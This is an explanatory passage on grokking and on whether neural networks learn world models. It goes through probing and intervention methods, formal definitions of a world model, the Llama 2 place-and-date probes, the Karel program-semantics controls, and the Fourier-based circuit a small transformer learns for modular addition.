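# World models and grokking: whether a network's internal structure matches human understanding and counts as reasoning

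## What grokking and world models are, and what is in dispute

Grokking is a rise in a neural network's accuracy on unseen examples that comes long after the network has fitted its training examples. A world model is an internal representation of the state or workings of whatever produced the data, such as the board behind a list of game moves or the street plan behind a list of turns. Both terms come up in a dispute about networks trained only to predict. Researchers disagree about whether such networks end up with internal structures worth comparing to human understanding or with a very large stock of correlations.

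### Training, memorising and generalising

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, engineers feed it examples with known answers, measure how far its outputs fall from those answers (the loss), and shift every weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the loss. Each round of shifts is called a training step, and a run may take thousands or millions of steps. Nobody writes down how the finished network should get from input to answer. As OpenAI (2025) notes in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, engineers set the rules of training but do not design the resulting behaviour.

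A network can reach a low loss by memorising, or storing the training answers roughly one by one, or by generalising, or finding a rule that also covers examples outside its training data. To tell the two apart, engineers hold some examples back from training and test the network on them afterwards. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) illustrates the difference with dots on a chart. A wiggly line through every dot fits those dots perfectly but misses new ones, which engineers call overfitting. Many lines pass through the same dots, so the data alone don't determine which rule a network will learn. Its inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to learn when several fit the data. Weight decay, a common way to change that bias, penalises large weights during training and so favours solutions that need less total weight.

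A network can pass a held-out test by using a heuristic, a narrow rule that gives right answers in many cases without capturing the general method. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a network trained to classify photographs of skin lesions. In its training data, malignant lesions more often had a ruler beside them, and the network became more likely to label any picture with a ruler malignant. Held-out photographs from the same collection would not expose this heuristic, because the rulers would follow the same pattern. An out-of-distribution test might, because its examples differ from the training data in some specified way. Mitchell describes one such test on a system that appeared to play the video game Breakout skillfully. When researchers shifted the paddle by a few pixels, which would hardly trouble a human player, the system's performance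 collapsed.

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might follow, and training raises the probability of the one that did follow. To produce text, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before their answer. Those steps are predicted text too, so researchers need to check whether they match the calculation inside the network.

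### The discovery of grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks at OpenAI to fill in tables of modular arithmetic, where numbers loop round as they do on a clock face (11 plus 2 makes 1). They used 97 numbers instead of 12. The full division table has 9,312 entries, and the researchers gave the network a random half and had it fill in the rest, a task they likened to a Sudoku. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 12 comes after 11, or that the symbols were numbers at all.

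Accuracy on the training half came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the half left out of training stayed near chance, barely changed before step 100,000, and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Anyone who checked at step 10,000 would reasonably have concluded that the network had memorised half the table and had finished learning.

According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), the team found this by accident when a member went on holiday and forgot to stop a training run. Automatic tests later turned up the unexpected accuracy. The name comes from the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein, who coined "grok" for an understanding so complete that the observer becomes part of the thing observed. The word is loaded, since here it refers to a shape on a graph. The 2022 paper popularised the name, although an earlier version, Power, Burda and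 colleagues' *Grokking* (2021), had already appeared at a conference workshop. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) credits Blanc and colleagues with noticing the behaviour in simpler systems in 2020.

Power and colleagues deliberately made the famous curve an extreme case. They left out weight decay and allowed ten times their usual number of steps, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. When the network trained on more of the table, training and validation accuracy tended to rise together. The delay grew quickly as the training share shrank. For one table of permutations, when the network had about 25 to 30% of the entries, removing a further 1% lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. On some tables, the networks never generalised within the steps allowed. For x³ + xy² + y, they only memorised the entries they were trained on, even when those made up 95%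 of the table.

In another experiment, the team replaced the answers to up to 3,000 training equations with random wrong ones, and the networks still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, including the wrong answers. The networks therefore had enough capacity to memorise the training set without learning a general rule. Researchers are still studying the puzzle of why a network with that much capacity ever learns a rule that fills in the missing entries.

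It is less clear whether large language models grok. They train on most of their text only about once, rather than repeating material long after memorising it. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined checkpoints saved while training a 7-billion-parameter model and found no single moment when it began to generalise. They did find what they call local grokking, in which the loss on a particular group of training texts levelled off first and scores on related test questions rose later, at different times for different groups. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that this analysis has no held-out split and scores the model only after a further round of training, which may have affected the result.

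Their own experiment used much smaller models and pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For five of the six grammatical patterns that qualified, the models reached 80% accuracy sooner on pairs whose key phrase had occurred word for word in the training text than on the other pairs. The analysis covered only the first 2,000 training steps, so the lag is far shorter than the one in the division table. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, uses "grokking" only for a large delay between fitting and generalising, and by that standard the language-model results are at most related to grokking.

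The delay in grokking, however long, does not show that anything like understanding has formed. Xu and colleagues proved that grokking occurs in ridge regression, a classical statistical method that fits a weighted sum to data, and that changing the training settings can lengthen or remove the delay. A weighted sum of fixed quantities has no hidden board or map to discover. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue more generally against treating grokking as an isolated puzzle with its own explanation. They see its value in testing broad theories of learning. To show that a network that groks has acquired some structure, researchers need evidence from inside the network.

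### Looking inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal workings that produce a network's behaviour. Researchers in the field examine activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. Activations change with every input, while the network's weights stay fixed after training. If a network that predicts moves in a board game keeps track of the board, its activations must represent the board somewhere, though probably not in one place. Geoffrey Hinton and others were already describing in the 1980s how a network can spread one concept over many units, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

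A probe is a small, separate model that researchers train to read a chosen fact from a network's activations, where the information may be spread across thousands of unlabelled numbers. They run the network on many inputs for which they know the fact (such as whether a certain square is occupied), record the activations, and train the probe to predict the fact from them. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations, so its success is more informative than that of a very powerful probe, which can extract information that is present only in a complicated form. But even a perfect linear probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it, as Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that activations contain so many numbers that a probe can fit a spurious pattern,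 and recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses.

Testing such a hypothesis requires an intervention, in which researchers change or remove part of the network's internal state and check whether the output changes as predicted. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, recount a well-known example from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers had found a pattern of activation that was strongest when the text or image concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When they forced it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge, instead of its usual answer that it has no physical form. This shows that the pattern can drive the output, but that level is far outside ordinary operation. Smaller changes, or removing the pattern, give better evidence of what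 it normally does.

Interventions also let researchers identify a circuit, a part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation. *Zoom In* (2020), an essay on finding algorithms in the connections between neurons, popularized the term. OpenAI describes a simple circuit in a small model that predicts code in the programming language Python, where text that opens with a single or double quotation mark must close with the same type. The circuit first records whether a mark is single or double, then looks back past the text in between to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end. The circuit still works when the rest of the model is removed, and the model fails at the task without it. To make the model easier to understand, the researchers forced most of its weights to zero during training. In ordinary models of similar ability, circuits for the same simple tasks are roughly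 16 times larger, according to the accompanying paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025).

Copying the opening mark works for any text, including text that was not in the training data. A circuit that does this is called a generalising circuit, because it computes answers by a method that also works on unseen examples instead of recalling stored answers.

### Two views and three questions

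On one view, language models only match surface statistics. They have learned which words tend to follow which, along with many heuristics, but don't understand what the words are about. Beckmann and Queloz, who reject this view, compare such a model to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary system that passes for intelligent by storing an enormous table of inputs and replies.

On the other view, the way to predict text very well is to model whatever produced it, and training pushes networks to do so. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has called text "a projection of the world" and argued that a network learns from it a compressed, usable representation of people and their circumstances.

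A 2022 survey that Mitchell cites asked language processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense, and they split almost evenly. Models have changed a great deal since then. Part of the disagreement may come from asking about models as wholes. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a single model can contain memorised fragments, heuristics and compact general methods, and that we should therefore ask which of these handles a given task.

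Even for a single task, the debate tends to conflate three questions: whether the network contains structure beyond stored answers, whether a person would use the same structure, and whether using it counts as reasoning. The second question concerns a person's mental model, the internal picture of how something works that people use to predict, explain and imagine alternatives. A network could have a great deal of structure that has nothing in common with that picture.

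Good answers alone reveal little about how a program produces them. In tic-tac-toe, each of the nine squares is empty or holds an X or an O, which gives at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, many of them impossible in play. A programmer can build a look-up table that lists every position with its best move. A program that finds the current position in the table and plays the listed move never loses, though nothing in it represents a line, a threat or an opponent. In a ranking of models that Mitchell describes, Jacob Andreas of MIT puts look-up tables at the bottom, and Mitchell wonders whether they should be called models at all.

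Suppose the programmer had filled in the list by running a second program that tracks the eight winning lines and looks ahead through the possible replies. The two programs would make identical moves in every position, so an observer could not tell from any record of games which program has internal structure and which has only a list. Held-out examples would not help either, because the list covers every position. The division table was a better test in this respect, because a network that fills in the missing half cannot be relying on stored answers alone.

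A third program might have a less familiar structure, in which the squares are numbered 2, 7, 6 along the top row, 9, 5, 1 along the middle and 4, 3, 8 along the bottom. Every winning line adds up to 15, and no other three squares do. The program can play perfectly by looking for three numbers with that sum, without representing the rows, columns and diagonals that a person looks for. Its moves are again the same, so an observer who knew that the program had internal structure would still not know whether it was the structure that people use.

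Looking inside the programs would answer both of those questions but not the third. The second program works through possible moves and their consequences. Someone who counts any general method for reaching right answers as reasoning will say it reasons. Someone who also requires the method to work when the rules change, so that three in a row now loses, will want to test that first. The list would fail that test at once, because all its entries were written for the old rules. Any reasoning behind the list was done by the programmer, who filled it in before the first game.

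## Definitions of a world model in people and in networks

Psychologists described internal models of the world long before anyone looked for one in a neural network. The best-known account is in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), by the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. Craik considered the power to predict events one of the most basic properties of thought. It lets engineers, for example, design a bridge with a margin of safety instead of building one haphazardly and seeing whether it collapses. He proposed that an organism might have in its head a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions. It could then try several actions on the model and carry out only the best one. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* gives a more everyday example: people know not to step in front of a moving train without trying it first.

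The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had suggested something similar in 1896, according to *What are mental models?*, an introduction to the psychological theory. On his account, a person reasons by forming a diagram of the situation the premises describe, noticing relations the premises did not mention, and experimenting on the diagram to check that those relations would always hold. For example, someone who hears that the bakery is left of the bank and the bank is left of the school can form a mental model by picturing the three in a row, and see from it that the bakery is left of the school.

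In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell describes human world models as compressed, simulatable and causal. A compressed model leaves out most of the detail of what it represents. A person can run a simulatable model forward to see what happens next. A causal model includes what makes things happen, so it remains useful after something changes. Her example is a photograph of people and a dog near a street crossing. A driver who came upon this scene would quickly work out how the people were related and what each was about to do. The driver could also say what would happen if a car honked loudly, or how the scene would differ if the dog belonged to the man. Questions about how things would be if some fact were different are called counterfactual.

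### Maps, orreries and simulators

Many useful models lack some of these properties. In a summer school talk, *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) compared three models of the solar system by the questions each lets a user answer. From a printed map with the planets' sizes and distances, a user can work out how many Earths would fit inside Jupiter's red spot, or how much farther Saturn is from the Sun than Mercury is. The map's advantage over a look-up table is that nobody had to write those answers down in advance. But the user can't work out from the map where the planets will be in three weeks.

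An orrery is a mechanical model whose planets move round the Sun when the user turns a crank. The user can find out when the planets will next line up, or how long after today's eclipse the next one will come. But the gears fix the orbits, so to find out what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places, the user would have to work out the new orbits by some other means and rebuild the orrery. A simulator that computes the gravitational pull between the bodies can handle the swap, but it needs far more computation and much more detailed starting conditions.

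Andreas concludes that being a model is a matter of degree, which depends on the questions a model can answer and on how much work it leaves to the user. He placed the language models of 2024 somewhere between maps and orreries when they generated text ordinarily, and thought they might be starting to move higher when they could use tools or write out intermediate steps. Mitchell adds that a map or an orrery is useful only to someone who can read it, and that researchers do not yet know what does the reading inside a brain or a network.

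*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) makes a different distinction, between world models for understanding and world models for prediction. A model for understanding compresses observations into a representation of the objects, relations and mechanisms in the present situation. It is trained to predict mainly because this pushes the representation towards the right structure. A model for prediction is judged by how good its forecasts are. A model can succeed at one and fail at the other. For example, a video generator may produce a realistic future but fail to keep a record of an object that is out of view, while a model that represents the scene correctly may render it badly. The team thinks that understanding should come first in models of the physical world, with prediction as a way to test it. The dispute over networks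 trained only to predict is about world models for understanding.

### Two routes to the same description

Unlike the accounts above, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a definition that experimenters can use to check a particular network. Li and colleagues set aside whether a network with a world model understands anything, and they keep the definition deliberately weak. A network must represent the current state of its world, as a map does, but need not be able to simulate anything. The definition concerns only the inside of the network. Some other researchers define a world model by behaviour, for instance by comparing a network's outputs with a finite automaton, a formal machine with a fixed set of states. Li and colleagues object that a look-up table for tic-tac-toe would then count as a model of the game.

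The definition starts with a world, W, which is whatever produced the data. An observation process, α, turns the state of the world into an input, X, and the network turns X into an output, Y. The experimenter splits the network's calculation at some layer into an earlier part, f₁, and a later part, f₂. The activations at the split are the internal state, Z.

M is a simplified description of the world, and there are two routes to it. On the direct route, a function φ₁ takes the state of the world and picks out the facts that the description keeps. The other route goes through the network: the world produces an input, the network turns that input into an internal state, and a reading function, g, extracts the description from the internal state. Z contains a world model if both routes lead to the same description, so that for every state w of the world

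φ₁(w) = g(f₁(α(w))).

Real networks are rarely exact, so a network can count as having a world model if it approximates one well. Li and colleagues also allow that a network may combine a world model with heuristics, as a network trained on the board game Othello appears to do.

Their main example is a network that Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The three researchers found a single neuron in the network whose value predicted whether a review was positive or negative as accurately as the best systems of the time.

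| Symbol | Role | In the review network |
|---|---|---|
| W | World that produced the data | Customers, their feelings and the circumstances in which they wrote |
| α | Observation process | Writing and collecting the reviews |
| X | Input | Text of a review |
| f₁ | Calculation before the cut | The network's processing of that text |
| Z | Internal state | Activations of the neurons |
| f₂ | Calculation after the cut | The network's final calculations |
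| Y | Output | Next character |
| M | Simplified description | The writer's sentiment |
| φ₁ | Direct route from W to M | A human labeller's judgement of the sentiment |
| F_W | Functions allowed as φ₁ | Judgements that a labeller can make quickly |
| g | Reading function from Z to M | Taking the value of the sentiment neuron |
| F_Z | Functions allowed as g | Taking the value of any one neuron |

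Suppose a customer is annoyed because a blender broke within a week. On the direct route, a labeller judges the customer's sentiment and records it as "negative". On the other route, the customer writes a review, the network processes the text, and the experimenter reads a low value from the neuron, which also means "negative". The condition holds if the two routes agree for nearly all reviews. A labeller usually has only the review to go on, so the label is a proxy for what the customer felt.

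The definition would be empty without the limits in the rows for F_Z and F_W. If g could be any function, an experimenter could use a second large network that recovers the wording of the review from the activations and then computes the sentiment. The condition would then hold even if Z were just a copy of the text. Similarly, if φ₁ could be any function, the experimenter could define it as whatever the second route produces, and the routes would agree automatically. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. For g, the usual class is weighted sums, which makes g a linear probe, and the review network meets an even stricter limit. For φ₁, there is often no mathematical description of the world, so they settle for functions that a person can readily understand and concede that this is vague.

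### Learned, emergent, causal and local models

A representation can meet the basic condition and still be uninteresting, so Li and colleagues define several further properties. A world model is *learned* if no comparably simple function can read M directly from the input. If one can, finding M in Z reveals nothing about the network's own processing.

A network's inputs can already contain a model of the system they describe. The state of a swinging pendulum consists of two numbers, its angle and its speed. A theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens implies that, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive readings are enough to reconstruct a state of n numbers, up to a smooth distortion. Five successive readings from a sensor that records only the angle therefore contain a model of the pendulum, and it would be unremarkable for a network trained on such readings to contain one too.

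The sentiment neuron easily passes this test when compared with single characters of the review, since no one character reveals how a customer felt. A weighted count of words such as "excellent" and "refund" would be a stricter comparison. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to decide which functions of the input are as simple as a given function of the activations, and the test's result can depend on that choice.

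Li and colleagues call a world model *emergent* if no simple function could read M from the output. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative has to represent sentiment because sentiment is its output, but a network trained to predict the next character doesn't have to. Other writers on AI often use "emergent" differently, for an ability that appears suddenly during training.

A model can be both learned and emergent while the network makes no use of it, because the information might sit in a part of Z that f₂ ignores. A *causally complete* model determines the whole output, so that some function φ₂ from M to Y gives the same results as f₂. Li and colleagues think such models may exist in small networks trained on tasks like modular addition, but are unlikely ever to turn up in ChatGPT. A weaker condition requires M to determine only some aspect of the output, A, which a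 function h extracts from Y:

h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z)).

They call a model that meets this condition *causal*, and add that A has to vary, since predicting a constant is uninformative. Radford and colleagues tested this kind of causation by intervention. The network wrote negative text when they fixed the sentiment neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. Here A is the sentiment of the generated text, h is readers' judgement of that text, and φ₂ maps the neuron's value to the sentiment it should produce. The model is only partial, because the neuron alone doesn't determine the next character. A later analysis cast doubt on the neuron's role in prediction, although Li and colleagues consider its results unclear.

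A *local* world model works only for some states of the world. Andreas and two colleagues used a probe to read the contents of imaginary beakers from the activations of language models fine-tuned on instructions for pouring and mixing coloured liquids. According to Andreas, the probe got a beaker's contents entirely right about 75% of the time, against 63% for a rule that always predicted no change. Nobody has shown that this representation plays any role when the same models process text about other subjects. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most we can expect to find in a general-purpose system.

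### Maps of places and dates in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, took the idea of a world model literally and tried to extract a map of the world from a language model. They compiled six lists of names with known locations or dates, each with about 20,000 to 40,000 entries. They fed every name to Meta's Llama 2 language models and recorded the activations at the name's last token. They then trained linear probes on some of the names to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, and tested them on the rest.

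The table gives results for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The error columns come from a second experiment, where chance is 0.5.

| Names | R² | Group left out of probe training | Error with group included | Error with group left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.911 | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
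| US places | 0.864 | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 0.359 | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.835 | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 0.746 | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

More complicated probes did hardly any better, so a weighted sum is enough to extract the information. Prompting the model for a place's latitude and longitude made little difference to the result, but putting ten random tokens before the name made it noticeably worse.

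A high R² doesn't prove that the network contains a map. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the activations might represent only which country each place is in. The probe could then learn the coordinates of each country's centre from its training labels and assign them to every place in that country. The predicted locations would look like a map whose geometry came from the probe.

As a test, Gurnee and Tegmark trained new probes with one whole country left out each time, and did the same with states, centuries and other groups. They measured the error for each name as the share of other names whose predicted positions fell closer to its true location than its own prediction did. For missing countries, the error more than doubled but stayed well below chance. The probes placed a missing country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this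 weak evidence that the network has spatial coordinates of its own, which a probe must learn to convert into latitude and longitude. They concede that a hierarchy of regions could also explain the result. For missing New York boroughs, the probes did little better than chance. They did much better with dates, and leaving out a whole century barely changed the error for historical figures.

They also looked for causal effects. In the smallest Llama 2 model, they found a neuron whose activation rose and fell with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they gave the model text stating that a work "was written in 19", fixing the neuron at different values changed the decade it predicted. Switching off a neuron related to location did the most harm to predictions such as "Europe" after a phrase about one of the continent's oldest cities. On Li and colleagues' definition, these results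 are signs of partial causation, with the decade or the continent as A. But the results concern single neurons and do not show that the model uses a map, for instance to work out which of two cities is farther north.

Li and colleagues use the Llama maps to illustrate their doubts about the "learned" condition. Places close together tend to come up in the same texts, so counting how often words occur near each other and compressing the table of counts to a few dimensions produces a rough map without training a neural network. Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh did something similar in 2012 for Middle-earth, using the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. If the counts already contain the map, we learn little about a network by finding the map in its activations. Li and colleagues conclude that more work is needed to tell whether Llama's map is learned.

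Gurnee and Tegmark note that earlier studies of this kind covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. But those studies used different place names and far less text than the two trillion tokens Llama 2 was trained on, so the results aren't directly comparable. A fair test would be to build a map from co-occurrence counts for the same 40,000 places and compare its accuracy with the probe's.

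The objection also depends on what counts as the input. Llama received only a name, and no simple function of the letters in "Los Angeles" yields its latitude, so the map passes if the input is read literally. It may fail if the input includes the statistics of the training text, as Li and colleagues seem to assume. Andreas cares less about where a map came from than about which questions it can be used to answer, and by that standard a map made from word counts is still a modest kind of model.

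### Controls for the probe

The country problem is an example of a general worry that a probe may supply the structure it appears to find. The same worry applies to the beaker study. Critics showed that a simple rule, checking whether the text had told someone to empty a beaker, accounted for most of the probe's accuracy, though Andreas says no such rule has fully matched it.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking a probe by giving each word a random part of speech and training the probe to predict these labels. If the probe can learn them, it can memorise, so its success with the real labels is weaker evidence that the network represents parts of speech. Li and colleagues suggest a related check that replaces f₁ with a random calculation. If a simple function can still read M from the result, the network's training is not what makes M readable.

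Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, devised a control that alters meanings instead. They trained a network on 500,000 short programs in Karel, a teaching language whose commands steer a robot around a grid. Five pairs of grids preceded each program, each pair showing the scene before and after the program ran. The text never included the states in between. By the end of training, the network wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples.

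Probes used the network's activations as it wrote each command to predict where the robot would be, which way it would face and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. Combined accuracy on these three predictions was 63.2% for a linear probe and 82.3% for the most powerful probe, a small neural network. But the activations might have held only the starting grids and a list of the commands so far, and the probes, rather than the network, might have learned to work out the commands' effects.

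Jin and Rinard kept the same programs and activations but changed what the commands meant. They recalculated the robot's states under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict them. If the activations held only a list of commands, the probes should have learned the new meanings as easily as the old. When "left" and "right" swapped meanings, the linear probe's accuracy fell to 57.3%. When they scrambled the commands more thoroughly, so that "turn right" meant "move" and "move" meant "turn left", it fell to 53.1%. The most powerful probe's accuracy fell less, to 80.6% and 76.1%.

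The scrambled version is the more demanding test, because swapping left and right largely mirrors the original path, and a probe could recover one path from the other. The most powerful probe still lost only about six percentage points on the scrambled version. The experiment is therefore evidence that the network represents the robot's state, but weaker evidence of how much of the measured accuracy comes from the network.

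The control also revealed a false positive early in training. A fifth of the way through, the network was writing the same nine-command program for every input. Probes scored well in this phase because they had so few programs to learn, and they scored just as well when left and right were swapped.

In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Rinard says it is an open question whether the network uses the robot's state to write its programs, and that the experiments were not designed to answer it.

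### Actions, causes and counterfactuals

Li and colleagues illustrate their definition with a robot vacuum cleaner whose world model is its position in a floor plan. The robot meets the definition if it represents where it is, even if it doesn't represent where turning left would take it, which its owner could easily predict. Li and colleagues leave actions and their results to future work, whereas Craik included the organism's possible actions in the model.

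Li and colleagues also use "causal" differently from Mitchell. They call a world model causal if it affects the network's output, while Mitchell means a model that represents what affects what in the world. A thermometer wired to a boiler has a causal model only in the first sense, because changing its reading turns the heating on or off, but it doesn't represent why rooms get cold.

Counterfactual questions depend on causation in Mitchell's sense. Andreas describes experiments in which researchers edited a language model's activations so that it treated Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, as the head of Apple. The model's output changed as intended, but its representation of Google did not change to match. A person who imagined the same move would probably wonder who was now running Google. Andreas compares the edit to tearing a piece out of a map, pasting it elsewhere and expecting the rest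 of the map to stay consistent.

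## Modular addition: a network that stops memorising and finds a general method

Modular addition is the best understood case of grokking because researchers have worked out how the trained network gets its answers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113, or 13. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training, about 3,830, and tested the network on the rest. As in Power and colleagues' tables, each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol.

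The network was a transformer, the kind of network used in large language models, but with only one layer. It looked up an embedding for each input symbol, a list of 128 numbers adjusted during training. An attention step then combined information about the two inputs, 512 neurons processed the result, and a final weighted sum gave each of the 113 possible answers a score. The network chose the answer with the highest score.

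Training lasted 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs, with weight decay. The network had memorised the training pairs by about epoch 1,400, but its accuracy on the other pairs remained low. At around epoch 10,000, that accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Four more runs from different random starting weights showed the same pattern, but the rise came at different times.

### Adding with angles

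The network's method resembles adding times on a clock with 113 hours. Each number t has an angle, 2πt/113, where 2π is a full turn, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. A total beyond a full turn wraps round to the right place without a separate step. The numbers can also go round the clock in other orders. At frequency k, counting up by one moves k places round the circle, so t has the angle wt, with w = 2πk/113.

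The embedding stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. Two formulas from school trigonometry turn the coordinates for a and b into the coordinates for their sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 55 + 71 at k = 1, the angles are 175.2° and 226.2°. They add up to 401.4°, which is a full turn plus 41.4°, the angle for 13. The first formula gives (−0.997)(−0.692) − (0.083)(−0.722) = 0.750, the cosine of 41.4°, and the second gives 0.662, the sine of 41.4°.

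The final weighted sum then scores each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) don't depend on the inputs, so the network can store them as fixed weights. The score is 1 for the right answer, where the remaining angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and lower for every other candidate.

One circle is enough in principle, but the right answer wins by only a tiny margin. At k = 1, the right answer 13 scores 1 and the wrong answer 14 scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, so a slight error elsewhere in the network could put 14 ahead. At k = 52, 13 still scores 1, but 14 is 166° away from it and scores −0.969. The network adds the two scores, which gives 13 a total of 2 and 14 a total of about 0.03.

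At every frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At k = 14, eight steps cover 112 places, one short of a full turn, so 21 scores 0.998. The network avoids these errors by scoring each candidate with the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over several frequencies, which were k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in the main training run. The table shows the scores for 55 + 71 with all five weighted equally, although the network weights some more than others.

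| Candidate c | k = 1 (not used) | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 21 | 0.903 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 29 | 0.630 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

The wrong answers 29 and 110, which are equally far from 13 in opposite directions, tie for the highest total among wrong answers. The right answer's lead has grown from 0.002 to 2.41.

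### Evidence that the network uses this method

Nanda and colleagues noticed that activations throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as they changed the inputs. They used a Fourier transform to split these waves into frequencies, and found that only a handful of the 56 distinct frequencies were strong in the embedding. The formula in the table, with weights fitted to the network, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. The multiplications took place in two of the four attention heads, which produced products of cosines and sines at a single frequency, and in most of the neurons, which computed similar products.

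A good fit could still be a coincidence, so the researchers tested it by changing the network's computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores sharply increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did not. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the remainder was mostly noise. The researchers also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values computed from trigonometric formulas. Accuracy stayed the same and the loss rose by only 3%.

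In another test, they removed the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the cosines and sines of the sum. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. Of the networks they trained with weight decay, every one that generalised used some version of the method, with two to five frequencies that differed from run to run.

This is close to what Li and colleagues call a causally complete model, because the position of the sum on five circles determines almost the whole output. It isn't emergent in their sense, since the sum is also the network's output. The circles themselves are more surprising, because the inputs were arbitrary symbols.

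### Gradual change behind a sudden rise

Once Nanda and colleagues had identified the network's method, they used two measurements to track how much of it was in place at earlier stages of training. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs with the five frequencies removed from the scores. It stays low in a network that has memorised its answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the circles. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five frequencies remain, so it falls as the generalising circuit becomes able to do the task alone. They used these measurements to divide training into three phases.

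| Phase | Epochs | Ordinary loss | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls on training pairs, stays high on unseen pairs | The five frequencies play no part |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat on both | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall and the weights shrink |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly on unseen pairs | Restricted loss keeps falling and the weights shrink quickly |

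For 8,000 epochs, the network was replacing one way of answering with another while its accuracy hardly changed. The generalising circuit was in place well before accuracy suddenly rose. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explain that the memorised solution was masking the circuit's effect. On an unseen pair, whatever the network has memorised adds arbitrary amounts to the scores, and the network answers correctly only if the circuit gives the correct answer a lead larger than this noise. Even if the lead grows and the noise shrinks slowly, accuracy will jump once the lead exceeds the noise for most pairs. In line with this, partway through training, deleting the frequencies that the circuit did not use improved the network's accuracy.

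Nanda and colleagues could identify the five frequencies to measure only once the network had finished training, and they say they cannot predict when the rise will come. They also found that the network can learn the method without the delay. When they trained it on 60% or more of the pairs, it generalised immediately and still ended up with circles.

### Why the general method wins

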